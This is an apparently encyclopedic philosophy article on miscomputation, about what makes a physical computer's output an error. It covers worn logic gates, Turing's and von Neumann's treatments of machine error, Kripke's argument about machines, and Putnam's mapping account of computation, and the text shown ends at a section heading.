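# Miscomputation: what makes a physical computer's output an error

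## What it means for a physical computer to make an error

Miscomputation occurs when a device computes in a way that violates a standard for what it should compute. It is hard to say what makes an output an error, because a computer's parts obey the same physical laws whether the computer is working properly or not. Philosophers of computing disagree on the question, and at least one has argued that, strictly speaking, there is no miscomputation.

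A single logic gate, the smallest part of a digital computer that computes anything, can show the difficulty. An example is a gate with two input wires, each at 0 or 5 volts, and one output wire. The output is 5 volts if the input voltages add up to more than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The maker sets the threshold at 7.5 volts, but years of wear lower it to 2.5.

| Inputs (volts) | Sum | Output of the new gate (threshold 7.5) | Output of the worn gate (threshold 2.5) |
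|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If we read 5 volts as 1 and 0 volts as 0, the new gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the worn gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Dewhurst (2020) uses a gate of this kind in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, but without specific voltages.

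If one input is 5 volts and the other is 0, the worn gate outputs 5, which most people would call an error. Yet the inputs sum to 5, and a circuit with a threshold of 2.5 must output 5 for that sum. An engineer who measured the gate today without knowing its past would label it a working OR gate. What makes the 5 wrong, apart from somebody's expectation of a 0?

A change in a gate's truth table doesn't by itself make its output an error, because engineers sometimes want such a change. NASA's *Multifunctional Logic Gate Controlled by Supply Voltage* describes a circuit that works as a NAND gate on a 3.3-volt supply and as a NOR gate on 1.8 volts (NAND and NOR are AND and OR with the output reversed). SAE Mobilus' *Multifunctional Logic Gate Controlled by Temperature* (2005) describes a related circuit designed to be NAND between 0 and 80 °C and NOR between 120 and 200 °C. Lowering the supply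 voltage in the first circuit changes the truth table of the same transistors, much as wear does with the gate above, but nobody calls the result a breakdown.

### Digits, rules and implementation

In mathematics, a computation is abstract and has no physical parts that could wear out. *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini, 2007) describes it as the sequence of strings produced by following a list of instructions for making new strings out of old ones, where each string is made of letters from a finite alphabet. A rule states how the outputs relate to the inputs. It must apply to every string of letters from the alphabet, and its output must depend on which letters the input contains and in what order. The rule for AND, for example, is a four-line table of 0s and 1s.

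Physical computation is computation by a concrete object, and implementation is the relation between such an object and the abstract computation it carries out. What this relation consists in is an open problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes the problem as finding what must be true for a physical system's transition from state p₁ to state p₂ to implement an abstract system's transition from s₁ to s₂. For the new gate, p₁ might be 5 volts and 0 volts on the input wires and p₂ the 0 volts on the output wire, while s₁ is the pair (1, 0) and s₂ is 0.

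A digit is a physical state, such as a range of voltages, that a digital computer treats as one symbol. It is the concrete counterpart of a letter in an abstract computation. No real wire sits at exactly 5 volts. On Piccinini's account, 4.8 and 5.1 volts count as the same digit because the parts of the machine respond to them alike, and respond differently to 0.1 volts. Voltages far from both standard values, here 0 and 5 volts, are not digits. A memory cell passes through such voltages each time it switches, but this does no harm as long as the machine's timing keeps other parts from reacting until the cell has settled.

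Which voltages count as the same digit therefore depends on how the device behaves, but the names "0" and "1" do not. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, regards the names as partly a matter of convention, and the gate supports this view. If 5 volts stands for 0 and 0 volts for 1, the new gate computes OR and the worn one computes AND. The two columns of voltages differ as much as before, but someone has to decide which voltage stands for which digit before either gate can be described as computing AND or OR.

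Tucker uses the term "computational structure" for the complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs that correctly describes a system. The mapping covers what the system would do as well as what it has done. A gate that only ever receives the inputs 5 and 5 still has one structure or the other, although its outputs would be the same with either threshold.

Calling a gate's output wrong takes more than a description of what the gate does. It also requires a computational norm, meaning whatever settles which computation the system ought to perform. The norm might come from a designer's intention, from the gate's role in a larger machine or, for a brain, from a history of natural selection. Engineers use a specification, a statement of what the system is meant to do. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of errors in computing systems, defines a computation as correct if it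 implements its specification. At the level of circuits, the inputs and outputs are voltages, so the definition applies directly to the gate. The worn gate is incorrect according to a data sheet for an AND gate, but correct according to one for an OR gate. An engineer who has the right data sheet needs nothing more to judge the gate, but philosophers dispute what makes that data sheet the right one for this particular piece of silicon.

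### Failing to compute, miscomputing and being misread

A computer can fail without miscomputing. If the battery that powers the gate goes flat, Tucker calls this a malfunction but not a miscomputation, because a device must compute in order to miscompute. He imagines three devices of the same kind that should all give a low voltage for a certain input. One does, a damaged one gives 9 volts, and the third is so badly broken that it gives nothing. He argues that the damaged device computes a different function from the working one, while the third computes no function at all, just as someone has not thrown a ball that never left their hand. Piccinini had used the term more widely, listing a failed battery among the causes of miscomputation. His usage suits a repair shop, where all that matters is that the machine failed, but Tucker's isolates the puzzle, because explaining why a device without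 power fails doesn't require a theory.

Outputs alone don't always show whether a gate is miscomputing or not computing at all. An AND gate without power may well have 0 volts on its output wire, which is the correct output for three of the four rows of the AND table. The worn gate is correct on only two. But the unpowered gate isn't computing, because no input could bring its output to 5 volts. Piccinini requires that a component able to carry one type of digit also be able to carry the other. A wire stuck at 0 volts fails this condition, so the voltage on it is not the digit 0.

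The worn gate with inputs 5 and 0 is the central case. It has power and responds to its inputs in a regular way, but it produces a different digit from the one that AND requires. With inputs 5 and 5, the same gate outputs 5, as it should. If a miscomputation is an output that differs from the correct one, which is roughly how Piccinini defined it, the gate has not miscomputed in this second case. In Tucker's explanation, which is based on the function, a system miscomputes when its behaviour manifests a computational structure that it should not have. By that standard, the worn gate miscomputes on all four rows, even though its output on two of them is correct by luck.

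People also misread correct outputs. Suppose a technician wires a lamp to the new gate and applies 5 and 0 volts. The gate correctly outputs 0 and the lamp stays dark, but the technician believes a dark lamp means 1 and writes down 1. Replacing the gate would not help, because the mistake is in the technician's reading of the lamp.

How to describe the central case depends on what computing is, and most of the debate is among three kinds of account. On a mapping account, a system computes when its physical states and transitions can be matched to those of an abstract computation, though some versions restrict which matchings count. On a semantic account, a system computes only if its states represent something. On the mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing digits according to a rule, where a part's "function" is what it is supposed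 to do.

### Why error became a test

Philosophers of mind had already had a similar argument about representation. Fred Dretske wanted to explain how a physical state can be about something, and he began with natural signs, such as the spots on the skin that are a sign of measles. Feser (2010) explains that such a sign cannot misrepresent, because it signifies whatever causes it. When a fault makes a doorbell ring, the ring is a natural sign of the fault, not of somebody at the button. Likewise, the worn gate's 5-volt output is a perfectly reliable sign that its inputs came to more than 2.5 volts.

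A theory on which everything signifies its own cause cannot explain how beliefs and pictures can be false. Stich, discussing Dretske's theory of belief, reports the resulting requirement that an analysis of representation must support a plausible account of misrepresentation. Dretske tried to meet this requirement by appealing to function. On his account, a state represents a thing if its function is to indicate that thing, and it can still have that function when it fails to perform it. In his 2015 blog post *The Importance of Miscomputation*, Piccinini describes the strong form of the standard view, on which something that cannot misrepresent does not represent at all, at least in any robust sense.

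Piccinini extended the requirement to computing in 2007 by making an explanation of miscomputation one of six features that a good account should have. Others adopted it, including Coelho Mollo, whose *Against computational perspectivalism* lists the distinction between correct computation and miscomputation among the three things a theory of physical computation must deliver.

The two kinds of error are nevertheless different, as Piccinini pointed out in his blog post. A system can compute correctly over false representations, or miscompute and still produce a true one. Suppose one of the gate's inputs is at 5 volts when a safety door is shut, the other is at 5 volts when an operator presses a button, and the output starts a machine. If the door sensor jams at 5 volts, the new gate will compute AND correctly but start the machine with the door open when the operator presses the button. If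 the sensor instead fails at 0 volts while the door is shut, the worn gate will start the machine when the operator presses the button. Its 5-volt output correctly indicates that the door is shut and the button is pressed, even though the gate computed the wrong function.

Representation comes with a norm, since a belief is supposed to be true, but computation has no obvious counterpart to truth, and this weakens the comparison between them. Someone who thinks of computing as a physical disposition like solubility will ask why a theory of it should have to make room for mistakes, since salt that fails to dissolve has not made one. Piccinini's other reason is stronger because it does not rest on the analogy. People who design and use computers spend much of their effort on preventing miscomputation, and a good account of computers should make sense of that effort. Engineers' talk of errors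 does need an explanation, but it might be more about designs and repairs than about computation. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, a defence of the semantic account, Shagrir (2022) warns in general terms that some lists of demands are too strict and so lead theories of computation into dead ends.

### A standard outside the device

Tucker thinks error needs a standard beyond the causal facts of the device. In his view, the gate's present internal workings determine what it computes, but what it should compute depends at least partly on something else, such as what its maker intended. The maker once set the threshold at 7.5 volts. That is a causal fact too, but it is part of the gate's history, and measurements of the gate as it is now may not reveal it.

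In *The Challenge of Miscomputation*, Fresco and Shagrir (2026) set out a dilemma for accounts that make a norm part of what computing is. If the norm for the gate is to compute AND, the worn gate does not comply, and so it does not compute at all. If the norm is only to compute some function, a gate that computes OR complies and has made no error. A norm-based account has to be strict enough to count the worn gate's output as an error while still counting the gate as computing.

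The example of the gate leaves open whether learned behaviour that nobody intended is the same kind of thing as a broken part. In a machine-learning system, a training process adjusts numerical weights using examples, and the finished weights, rather than instructions someone wrote, determine what the system does. When such a system does something its developers never wanted, every gate in its hardware may still be working as its data sheet specifies.

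Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, argue that the usual ways of sorting computer errors fit learned models badly, because a learned model's function emerges from its training data and it has no functional specification of its own. They consider a program meant to classify faces by gender traits, which labels a man with feminine features as female. In one sense the program has done what it was meant to do, but it is still wrong about him. They propose to judge the model only together with the data and the procedure that produced it. That gives an investigator more to examine, but it is much less clear who could have specified the correct output for the man's photograph in advance than it is for a logic gate, whose correct outputs were listed before anyone switched it on.

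## Turing, von Neumann and Kripke on machine error, 1950 to 1982

Alan Turing, John von Neumann and Saul Kripke wrote about machine error long before Piccinini made miscomputation a test for theories of computing. Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake in 1950, and von Neumann showed in 1952 how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Both assumed that somebody had decided what the machine was meant to do. Kripke argued in 1982 that, without such a decision, nothing in the machine makes any of its outputs a mistake.

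### Turing's two kinds of error

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) introduces the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He considers the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, so the interrogator could expose the machine by setting it sums. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would give some wrong answers on purpose, and that a mechanical fault would probably show up as a badly chosen mistake. Since the program may require a wrong answer, a wrong answer alone doesn't show that the machine has a fault.

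Turing thought the objection confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine's output has a meaning and what it means is false.

Turing points out that philosophers like to ignore faults, and that they are then discussing abstract machines, which he calls "mathematical fictions rather than physical objects". By definition, these cannot commit errors of functioning. An abstract machine consists only of its rules and has no physical parts that could fail. If its rule for AND gives 0 for the inputs 1 and 0, then anything that gives 1 for them is following a different rule and is a different abstract machine. A physical gate, however, can be identified by its place on a circuit board, so we can still call it the same gate after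 its behaviour has changed.

A machine can make errors of conclusion without being faulty. Turing imagines a machine that does nothing but repeatedly type "0 = 1". Every part may be working as its designers intended, and the output is false only because the marks stand for numbers and equality. His more realistic example is a machine that draws general conclusions from the cases it has met. English children who do this, he says, may decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. We must expect any method of this kind to give wrong results occasionally, even when nobody made a mistake in designing it.

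Dewhurst reports that Turing's distinction inspired Fresco and Primiero, writing in 2013, to distinguish errors of functioning from errors of design. A design error is a mistake in the plan, manufacture or program, which the machine then carries out faithfully. Several taxonomies of computer error build on this version, but it replaces Turing's errors of conclusion with a different category. An error of conclusion is a false output, whereas a design error is defined by where the mistake came from. A programmer's slip that makes a machine print a false sum is both. A machine that generalises can reach a false conclusion by a well-designed method, which is an error of conclusion but not of design. A lift whose program opens the doors a second too late has a design error but makes no error of conclusion, because opening doors is not a statement that could be false.

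The lift does not fit clearly into Turing's scheme. He judges a machine by what it "was designed to do", which could mean what the drawings specify or what the engineer wanted. A lift built exactly to a mistaken drawing does what the drawing specifies but not what the engineer wanted. Turing would probably not have counted this as an error of functioning, because he requires a mechanical or electrical fault.

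Turing distinguished error from surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he worked out what to expect in a hurry, for instance by assuming that two voltages were the same. In those cases the mistake was in his calculation. An unexpected output is therefore an error of functioning only if the machine has departed from its design.

### Von Neumann's reliable machines from unreliable parts

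Engineers who worked with vacuum tubes could not set faults aside as philosophers could. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) treated error as essential to a machine's operation and as important to its design as the intended logic. He gave the work as lectures at the California Institute of Technology and published it in 1956. He called his treatment ad hoc and believed that error should eventually have a thermodynamic theory, as information already did.

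Von Neumann's machines are boxes with input and output lines, each either stimulated or not. Apart from its time delay, a box with one output is fully described by a list of the input combinations that stimulate the output. Two inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible lists, including AND and OR.

Von Neumann poses the problem of reliability by taking as given the function the machine is to perform, the type of component available, and the probability ε that a component malfunctions in one operation. An error is thus a departure from a function that somebody has already chosen. He also requires ε to be less than ½. A component that departed from AND nine times in ten would agree with NAND nine times in ten, so an engineer would do better to relabel it as a NAND gate. The same record of outputs gives a different error rate for each of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs,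 so we cannot determine from the rate alone which function the component should perform.

Small errors accumulate. One of von Neumann's examples is a memory component that keeps a signal alive by feeding its output back into its input. If ρₛ is the probability that the component is still in the right state after s cycles, then

ρₛ₊₁ = (1 − ε)ρₛ + ε(1 − ρₛ).

The first term is the probability that the component was right and did not slip, and the second is the probability that it was wrong and slipped back. With ε = 0.01, the probability of being right falls from 1 to about 0.57 after 100 cycles. It approaches ½ as the cycles continue, and reading the memory becomes no better than guessing.

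Von Neumann's remedy was to build the machine in triplicate, give all three copies the same input and accept the output of the majority. In the simplest case, each copy is wrong with probability p, the copies fail independently and the vote itself never fails. Each output line has only two states, so two wrong copies always agree and outvote the third. There are three ways to choose two wrong copies, which gives a probability of 3p²(1 − p) that exactly two are wrong. All three are wrong with probability p³. The vote is therefore wrong with probability

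3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01, this is 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298, or about one error in 3,400 operations instead of one in 100.

Von Neumann did not assume a perfect vote. His voter is a component like any other and fails with probability ε. The final output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. If η is the probability that each copy is wrong, the result is

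ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

| Error probability of each copy | After a perfect vote | After a vote by a component with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000298 | 0.0103 |
| 0.10 | 0.0280 | 0.0374 |
| 0.30 | 0.2160 | 0.2217 |

If the copies are no worse than the voter, voting makes the output slightly less reliable. The method helps when each copy is a large network that fails much more often than a single component. Repeating the procedure, with three copies of the triplicated machine and another vote, reduces an error rate of 10% to 3.7%, then to 1.4%, and eventually to about 1.03%. The error rate can never go below ε, because the machine's last component fails that often. If ε is 1/6 or more, repeated voting drives the error rate to ½, which makes the output worthless.

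These figures assume that the three lines entering a voter should agree. Some components in a working network combine signals that can differ without any error, and the errors on their inputs add up. Von Neumann proved that a modified construction controls error in any network without feedback loops as long as ε is below about 0.0073. But each additional step in the longest chain of operations roughly triples the number of components. For 160 steps the factor is 3¹⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

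He therefore proposed a second method, multiplexing, which carries each signal on a bundle of lines. In his example, a bundle counts as positive if at least 93% of its lines are stimulated, negative if at most 7% are, and as a malfunction if the share is in between. After each logical operation, extra components push the bundle back towards 0% or 100%. With components that fail once in 200 operations, he put the probability of malfunction at about 0.03 for bundles of 1,000 lines and at less than one in a billion for bundles of 10,000. A machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to average eight hours between errors. He judged this impractical with the components of his day, though cheaper forms of redundancy now help data centres cope with faulty processors.

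An engineer can recognise one kind of failure in such a machine without knowing its function. A bundle with half its lines stimulated carries no digit, like a voltage midway between the two standard values. A bundle with 95% of its lines stimulated does carry a digit, but only someone who knows the intended function can tell whether it should have been 5%.

Voting has a similar limit. It corrects a copy whose output differs from that of the other two, but if all three are built from the same faulty drawing, they will give the same wrong answer. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and a shared design error violates that assumption.

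Von Neumann also applied multiplexing to the human nervous system. He took an error there to mean a serious one and, because people do not ordinarily observe such errors, allowed one every 10,000 years, which required bundles of about 28,000 lines. With no design to consult, he had to identify errors in the brain by what an observer would notice, whereas an error in the vacuum-tube machine was a departure from the function its builders had chosen.

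One of his examples shows that an error may leave no trace in a component. A component that feeds its output back to itself fires on every other beat, either the even ones or the odd ones, and so stores one bit. If it slips once, it fires on the other set of beats until it slips again. In the meantime it behaves exactly like a component set to those beats from the start, so an engineer who examined it would find nothing wrong.

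### Kripke's argument about machines

Kripke thought that every machine is in this position if we consider it apart from its makers and users. He made the argument in a long footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and developed it in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016) sets it out in *Kripke on Functionalism*, using a transcript of one of the lectures. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, just as a step in a program is defined by what it does, whatever material carries it out. On one version, the mind is a program that the brain runs. Kripke asked what could make it true that a physical object is running one program rather than another.

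The footnote starts from Wittgenstein's remarks on ideal and real machines. In a related passage that Gandon discusses, Wittgenstein observes that we talk as if a machine's parts could move in only one way, and forget that they might bend, break off or melt.

Kripke's book is mainly about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* outlines the book's puzzle. Somebody who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant quaddition, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. On that reading the correct answer is 5. All the person's past answers fit both functions, so they cannot show which one the person meant.

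The argument about machines begins with the fact that they are finite. A real machine has limited storage, so some numbers are too long for it. If a machine multiplies only when it can give the product of any two numbers, then no real machine multiplies. Kripke spent part of his lecture on finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can add two numbers digit by digit, because it only has to remember the carry, but it cannot multiply numbers of every length.

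We could instead say that the machine imperfectly carries out a program written for an ideal machine with unlimited storage, since real machines sometimes malfunction and eventually break down for good. The outputs a machine produces in its lifetime will fit multiplication apart from some errors, but they will also fit other functions. Burgess describes one called "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and 0 otherwise. If no one ever enters a number as large as the limit, no output will distinguish the two functions.

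Considering what the machine would do, as well as what it does, doesn't help identify its errors. A calculator with a weak gear may be disposed to give the right answer for its first thousand sums and a wrong one for the next. Both dispositions are equally real and result from the same physical parts. A complete list of the machine's dispositions would include all its failures without marking them as failures.

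Somebody might try to remove the failures by asking what the machine would do if it were not malfunctioning. Kripke answers that to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, which is not a physical property, although malfunctioning as an implementation of a particular program may be one. Burgess regards this answer as the crucial step. Measurements can establish that the worn gate fails as an AND gate and works as an OR gate, but not which of the two it is supposed to be. Burgess adds that a full statement would also have to say how the physical states match the program, for instance whether 5 volts stands for 1 or 0.

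We rarely notice this relativity, because people design the machines we use with definite intentions. Kripke asks us to consider a machine that fell from the sky. We could not tell from anything about such a machine which of its outputs were failures.

A reader of the 2015 blog post on miscomputation asked Piccinini how the topic differed from Kripke's. He replied that Kripke was writing about people who follow rules, whereas miscomputation concerns brains and artificial computers, and that the connection deserved further work. The two topics are closer than his reply suggests, because Kripke had already asked in the footnote what makes a machine's output a malfunction.

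### An adder that returns 44 for 200 + 100

An eight-bit adder, for example, takes two numbers from 0 to 255, each as eight binary digits, and returns eight binary digits. In binary, 200 is 11001000 and 100 is 01100100. Their sum is 300, or 100101100, which has nine digits. The adder drops the first digit, which represents 256, and returns 00101100, or 44.

The output 44 is wrong for ordinary addition but right for addition modulo 256, which subtracts 256 whenever the total reaches 256 or more. Of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, the adder gives the ordinary sum for 32,896 and a number 256 too small for the other 32,640, but it gives the correct sum modulo 256 for all of them. If a device computed whatever function best fits its behaviour, this one would compute addition modulo 256, even if its owner bought it to add up prices.

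Whether 44 is an error depends on what the adder is used for. A cash register that counts in cents would undercharge the customer by $2.56. If the adder instead tracks a dial with 256 positions, numbered from 0 to 255, then 44 is correct. A dial that starts at 0 and moves forward 200 places and then 100 more stops at 44, and an output of 300 would match no position. The gates work correctly in both machines, but the cash register has a design error because an engineer chose an adder that was too small. In Turing's terms, the cash register makes no error of functioning, but it makes an error of conclusion if its output is supposed to state the total.

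The adder's output also depends on which wires we count. Many adders have an extra wire for the ninth digit. If we include that wire, the adder has returned 300 after all.

A broken part can raise the same question. If the connection that carries a 1 from the lower four digits to the upper four snaps in an eight-digit binary adder, the adder will return 16 for 24 + 8. In a cash register, that is an error of functioning. Yet engineers sometimes block this carry on purpose, so that one adder can add two pairs of four-digit binary numbers at once. A technician who knew only the wiring could therefore predict every output but could not tell whether the adder was damaged.

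Larger computers have such limits too. Feser (2012) defends Kripke's argument in *Kripke contra computationalism*. One of his readers, a computer scientist, commented that all computers "quadd" in this sense, because every machine instruction has a largest number it can handle. Software can handle longer numbers by splitting them into pieces, but eventually the machine runs out of storage.

### Opening the machine

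Feser wrote in his post that, whatever a machine has done so far, its next output might be the 5 that fits quaddition. Other readers objected that an engineer could look inside the machine. They could say that a machine that switched to 5 when the numbers reached 57 would need parts to detect those numbers, and that an ordinary adder has no such parts.

They are right about numbers within the adder's capacity. Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. His challenge was to someone who sees only the replies, and a person who could read the program could predict them. Likewise, the wiring of a working adder fixes its answer to 68 + 57 in advance, so the adder cannot switch to a different rule at 57.

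Feser also gives a version of the argument that avoids this objection. Relative to a sufficiently odd program, a machine with a stuck gear may be working correctly, and a gear that moved freely would be the malfunction. Inspection can show that the gear is stuck and what the machine will do as a result, but not whether the gear ought to move.

### Ideal conditions and the designer's intention

The most natural reply to Kripke is that a machine computes the function it would compute under ideal conditions, without wear, faults or limits on storage. Buechner (2011) explains in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* why Kripke thought this circular. To idealise a machine's behaviour, we have to decide which features to remove as defects, and that depends on which function we take the machine to compute. An ideal adder for the cash register would have enough digits to hold 300, whereas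 an ideal adder for the dial would still return 44, and extra digits would make its output wrong.

Philosophers have tried to avoid the circle by comparing failures to interference from outside. A glass wrapped in padding is still fragile, but the padding masks its disposition to break when dropped. Perhaps the adder likewise has a disposition to add correctly, which its limits mask. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject this solution for people who follow rules, arguing that some of the interfering conditions are relatively permanent and belong to the person. The point applies at least as well to the adder, because removing its eight-digit limit would mean building a different adder, whereas removing the padding leaves the glass itself unchanged.

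According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, the sceptic claims that a finite person has no dispositions for handling numbers beyond their reach, not merely that we cannot discover those dispositions. If that is correct, a better physical theory of the adder would not tell us what the same adder would do with a ninth digit.

The designer's intention is a better standard of error, at least for artefacts, because applying it doesn't require imagining ideal conditions. If the maker intended an AND gate, the worn gate is faulty. Kripke accepted that we ordinarily judge machines this way. But as Feser remarks, appealing to the designer concedes Kripke's main point, because the standard then comes from outside the machine.

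It also raises the question of whose intention counts. The manufacturer of the adder may have intended addition modulo 256, while the engineer who put it in a cash register intended ordinary addition. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate what it computes and what competence that user must have, but answers neither question. For the adder, it seems reasonable to judge the part by the manufacturer's specification and the cash register by the engineer's. By those standards the part works but the register doesn't, as a repair shop would also say.

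A deeper problem is that the sceptic can also question what the designer meant. We can ask an engineer which function she meant, as Burgess notes, but Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant addition and not some deviant function that agrees with everything she has said. If nothing does, her intention cannot settle what the machine should do. However, this doubt applies to all meaning, including that of data sheets, contracts and philosophical arguments, so it gives no special reason to deny that machines make errors.

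Brains are a harder case because nobody designed them. Feser reports Buechner's argument that natural selection cannot take the designer's place, because for any program selection might have favoured, there is another with equal survival value. This argument is convincing when two functions differ only on inputs that an animal's ancestors never received, but much less so when the difference affected their survival. If a circuit in the animal's brain helped its ancestors survive because it responded only when two signals arrived together, selection could favour AND over OR, even if it could not exclude every deviant function that agrees with AND in all past cases.

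### Stabler's answer and Buechner's defence

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued that a minor addition to the standard account of computing was enough to escape Kripke's criticism without circularity. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, quotes the definition that Stabler proposed. A physical system computes a function f if it meets two conditions:

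1. There is a way of reading its physical input states as arguments of f and its physical output states as values of f.
2. Physical laws guarantee that, in certain circumstances and if the system satisfied conditions of normal operation for long enough, each sequence of inputs would lead to outputs that we read as the correct value of f.

The phrase "for long enough" allows for machines with finite lifespans. A machine that will break down next year can still compute a function defined for infinitely many arguments, because the definition concerns what would happen if the machine kept operating normally.

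Stabler's example is a wire that carries voltage pulses. If n pulses enter one end and nothing interferes, then by the laws of physics n pulses leave the other end. When we read n pulses as the number n, the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. The wire is so simple that there is very little room for disagreement about how it works.

In Ramos-Díaz's version of the example, the wire cannot carry more than ten pulses, and a longer sequence produces no output. We could call the wire a limited device for computing identity, or an excellent device for computing "quidentity", a function that returns numbers up to ten unchanged and gives 0 for any larger number. If eleven pulses are sent, the lack of output is a failure on the first description and correct on the second. He imagines a planet where people use quidentity as we use identity. They would admire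 the wire, and no physical fact about it would prove them wrong.

Buechner objects, and Ramos-Díaz agrees, that Stabler's conditions of normal operation depend on what the wire is supposed to compute. Carrying eleven pulses is normal if the wire should compute identity, but a sign that something has gone wrong if it should compute quidentity. We can therefore use Stabler's definition to conclude that the wire computes identity only if we have already assumed that it is for identity.

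Stabler could defend the definition by listing normal conditions in physical terms, as engineers often do when they specify a supply of 5 volts and a temperature between 0 and 70 °C, without mentioning any function. The definition would then not be circular, and it would yield definite results, since the laws of physics determine what the device does under the listed conditions. But many such lists are possible. If one requires the gate's threshold to be 7.5 volts, the gate computes AND, and if another requires 2.5 volts, it computes OR. Both lists are equally physical. Stabler's definition is therefore useful for establishing what a device computes under stated conditions, but it gives no reason to call one set of conditions normal.

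Buechner has done the most to keep Kripke's argument under discussion. His 2011 chapter drew on a transcript and tape recordings of the lectures, which Kripke had not published, and his 2018 paper extended the argument from minds to computers. He pictures the rival interpretations of a machine's run as a branching tree. At each step, we can count what happened as normal operation or a breakdown, and different choices correspond to different functions. With two branches at each step, a run of ten steps has 1,024 paths.

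In 2018 he concluded that the usual definition of a computer, as a physical machine for performing physical computations, is in jeopardy, and that we may never know just what computers are. He distinguishes weak scepticism, which leaves some source of evidence open, from strong scepticism, which leaves none, and denies that his argument is merely weak scepticism. The examples do not support a conclusion this strong. The adder's data sheet and the engineer's plans are evidence of what each machine should compute, unless the sceptic also has a reason to reject everything people write down about their intentions. According to Burgess, Kripke himself thought that the designer's intentions ordinarily settle what a machine should compute.

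Ramos-Díaz draws a different conclusion from the same argument. People do follow definite rules of logic and mathematics, he argues, but no physical thing does so by its physical properties alone, so the human capacity for mathematics must go beyond the physical. The example of the wire that stops at ten pulses shows only that the present physical properties of one device do not settle which function it should compute. The device's history, its makers' drawings and the machine that contains it are outside the device, but they are physical too. Ramos-Díaz would answer that drawings need a mind to interpret them. Whether that is so depends on a theory of meaning, which the example does not provide.

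## Error when computation is a mapping from physical to abstract states, 1960 to 2024

Stabler's definition is a mapping account of computing. Hilary Putnam proposed the simplest account of this kind in 1960. In 1988 he argued that, under this account, almost any object performs almost any computation. Later accounts add restrictions to avoid that result. These restrictions exclude rocks from computing with varying success, but they do much less to explain why the worn gate's output is wrong.

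### Putnam's simple mapping account

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Putnam's account as two conditions. A physical system S performs a computation C just in case:

1. there is a mapping f from physical states of S, or groups of them, to the states of C; and
2. for every transition s₁ → s₂ in C, if S is in a physical state that f maps to s₁, it then goes into a state that f maps to s₂.

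The mapping has to group physical states because a wire can be at any of infinitely many voltages, whereas a logic gate uses only two digits. The "if" in the second condition is weak because it covers only what actually happens, so a transition that never occurs counts as matched.

The encyclopedia uses a rock in the morning sun to show how little this requires. The rock's temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, as does a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input.

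### Every rock runs every program

Putnam turned this kind of example into a theorem. Like Kripke, he was arguing against functionalism. If a rock runs every program, then running the right program cannot be what gives something a mind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out the construction for an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B. The physical system can be any ordinary object, observed from 12:00 to 12:07.

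1. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the object, so its complete physical state, down to the last detail, is never the same twice.
2. Let s₁ be the collection of complete states that the object passes through in the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Since no complete state recurs, the collections do not overlap.
3. Define a as the state of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and b as the state of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
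4. Map a to A and b to B. The object has now gone through ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

The same recipe works for any other automaton without inputs, because we can group the minutes however its rules require. John Searle made a similar claim in 1990, without proof, when he wrote that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running the word processor WordStar. According to Schweizer's *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account* (2019), Jack Copeland supplied a proof in 1996, although Copeland went on to reject the simple mapping account.

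A lamp that should be on and off in alternate minutes, starting with on, illustrates the consequence for error. It stays on in the fourth minute, so the sequence is on, off, on, on, on, off, on. Putnam's recipe lets us group the lamp's fourth-minute states with its states from the minutes when it was off, because they differ in some detail of temperature or position from its states in all the other minutes. Under that mapping, the lamp alternated without a fault. We can also group the states of a perfect lamp so that it appears to stick.

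For every output, then, some mapping makes it right and another makes it wrong. An output therefore can't be correct merely because some mapping makes it right, and judging an output to be an error presupposes a choice among mappings. This doesn't imply that there are no errors.

### Relabelling the worn gate

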